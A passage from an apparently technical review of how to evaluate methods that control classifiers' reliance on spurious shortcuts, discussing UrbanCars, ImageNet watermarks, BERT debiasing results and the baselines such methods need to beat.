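- Researchers usually measured ID accuracy after retraining on VQA v2, where opposite answers such as "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that works by inverting common answers has little to invert there, so its cost stays hidden.

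To demonstrate the problem, Teney, Kafle and colleagues built baselines with no practical use. One draws answers at random, without using the image, with probabilities inversely related to their frequencies in training. Another runs an ordinary model and always discards its top-ranked answer. A baseline that answers at random beat the best published methods on some types of question.

A test should first state what the user is assumed to know about the new data. If the user knows q, the method should set the control from q by a rule fixed in advance. If the user has only unlabelled data, the method has to estimate q from them. If the user knows nothing, the method can choose the setting only from data like the training set, as Honda and colleagues did when they tuned their mixture of experts. The baselines should receive the same information, and ID and OOD accuracy should be measured on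 the same trained network.

Dembinsky and colleagues chose each method's strength by its accuracy on images with random shortcuts, then reported gains on the same kind of image. Their figures therefore show what a user could gain by knowing that the shortcut was no longer linked to the label. A user who didn't know this might choose a different strength and gain less.

Lee and colleagues propose a way to tune on a validation set that is as skewed as the training set. Their Align-Conflict score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on examples where the shortcut is right and accuracy on examples where it is wrong (exceptions). On Waterbirds with 0.5% exceptions, choosing models by this score instead of average accuracy raised accuracy on exceptions from 33.3% to 52.1%, averaged over nine training methods. The score requires shortcut labels for the validation set and enough exceptions in it. At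 a rate of 0.5%, 1,000 validation images would contain only five.

Choosing c by this score also leads to the same policy whatever q the user expects. In the worked example, the score is 62.7% at c = 1, 78.5% at c = 0.5 and 84.1% at c = 0, so the choice is always c = 0. A user who expects q = 0.8 can instead weight the same two accuracies by 80% and 20%. By the linear formula above, this estimates accuracy at q = 0.8 without validation data from that distribution.

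### Several shortcuts at once

UrbanCars tests classifiers on images with two shortcuts. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) pasted cars onto urban or rural backgrounds and placed another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. The label depends on the type of car, with sedans and hatchbacks counted as urban and trucks and vans as rural. In training, the background and the object each match the label 95% of the time, independently, so both are wrong in only 0.25% of images.

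The table shows accuracy for some of their methods. "Labels" means the shortcut labels that a method received. DI is domain-independent training, and subsampling is the balanced subsampling from the previous section. The last two columns, one per shortcut, show how many points accuracy drops when that shortcut is wrong instead of right and the other is right half the time. They are calculated from the reported accuracies.

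| Method (labels) | ID | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead | Effect of background | Effect of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% | 37 | 33 |
| Group DRO | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 18 | 40 |
| Group DRO (object) | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% | 44 | 13 |
| DI | 94.7% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% | −1 | 28 |
| DI (object) | 94.2% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% | 38 | −1 |
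| Subsampling (object) | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% | 64 | 1 |

When group DRO received background labels, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 69.1% on images where only the object was misleading. Every method that received labels for one shortcut also lost accuracy on images where only the other was misleading. Li, Evtimov and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut amplifies reliance on the other.

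The lost accuracy is real, but part of it has a simpler cause. Under standard training, a helpful background often outweighs a misleading object. A classifier that ignores the background loses this help, so the object can mislead it more often even if the object's weight hasn't changed. Counting helpful and misleading backgrounds equally reduces this distortion. On that measure, the object's effect rose from 33 to 40 points with group DRO but fell to 28 with DI. The clearest amplification came from subsampling with object labels, which raised the background's effect from 37 to 64 points.

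When group DRO received background labels, the classifier became more vulnerable to a misleading object. Accuracy where both shortcuts mislead would not have revealed this, because it rose from 28.4% to 39.5%.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. In their comparison of debiasing methods, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points after standard training and by 36 after training against reliance on texture. The six-point difference is only weak evidence that training against texture amplified reliance on the watermark, because the class has 50 validation images and the difference amounts to three of them.

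In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested a known and a hidden shortcut in six text and number tasks. They measured how often BERT's predictions followed each shortcut on data where neither was linked to the label, so 50% means no influence. They then applied reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularisation against the known shortcut.

When a model had to work out what a pronoun referred to, its predictions followed the known shortcut 92% of the time and the hidden one 73%. With a product of experts, they followed the known shortcut 48% of the time and the hidden one 100%. Accuracy on data without either shortcut stayed near 50%, which is chance. Testing only the known shortcut would have made the debiasing look almost perfect, even though the model had never learned the task. In an easier task, comparing the first numbers in two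 lists, the rate at which predictions followed the hidden shortcut rose only from 53% to 60%, and accuracy stayed at about 94%.

Part of the increase may again come from removing a stronger signal that used to decide the answer. The change in log-odds for each shortcut would show whether its weight had changed. A tester should also measure accuracy on every combination of helpful and misleading shortcuts, though no such test can cover hidden ones. For each setting of a fixed classifier, this requires four accuracies for two shortcuts, eight for three, and 2ᵏ for k.

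### Baselines

A controllable method should first beat baselines that don't control reliance on the shortcut. One baseline is to move the decision threshold, which can raise accuracy on a rare group by predicting its label more often. Another, useful on reversed data, is to guess randomly in inverse proportion to training frequencies. If a method can't beat these baselines on a given test, the result is little evidence that it controls shortcut use.

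Rebalancing is a harder baseline to beat. A designer can train a few models on data resampled to different values of q and let the user choose among them. In Müller and Berens's X-ray experiment, training with full rebalancing converged in two minutes, compared with 52 for the mutual-information method. The AUC on reversed data was 84% with rebalancing and 85% with the mutual-information method. A control that works after training avoids training several models, but it should come close to the resampled models' accuracy at each q.

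The most important baseline may be a choice between two models, a standard one and one that ignores the shortcut. The designer trains both, and the user picks whichever should do better at the expected q. In the worked example, continuous control beats this baseline by 2.7 points at q = 0.73, where the better model changes, but gains nothing at q = 0.5 or q = 0.9. Its average gain over q = 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 is only 0.7 points, so an experiment has to be precise to detect it. Control can gain more when the shortcut's link to the label is reversed. At q = 0.1, a control that reaches c = −1 scores 8.9 points more than the better of the two models.

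The switch can also be automatic. Li, Evtimov and colleagues train a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, such as those with changed texture or an added watermark, and another classifier that sets each layer's weight. On UrbanCars, this method scored 96.7% on in-distribution data and 90.8% on images where both shortcuts were misleading. On ImageNet, the watermark lowered accuracy by 6.2 points with the learned switch and by 17.8 points when all layers had equal weight. But like the router in the sixth section, this switch depends on how the images look, not on q. A method that estimates q should be compared with this switch on test sets where only q changes.
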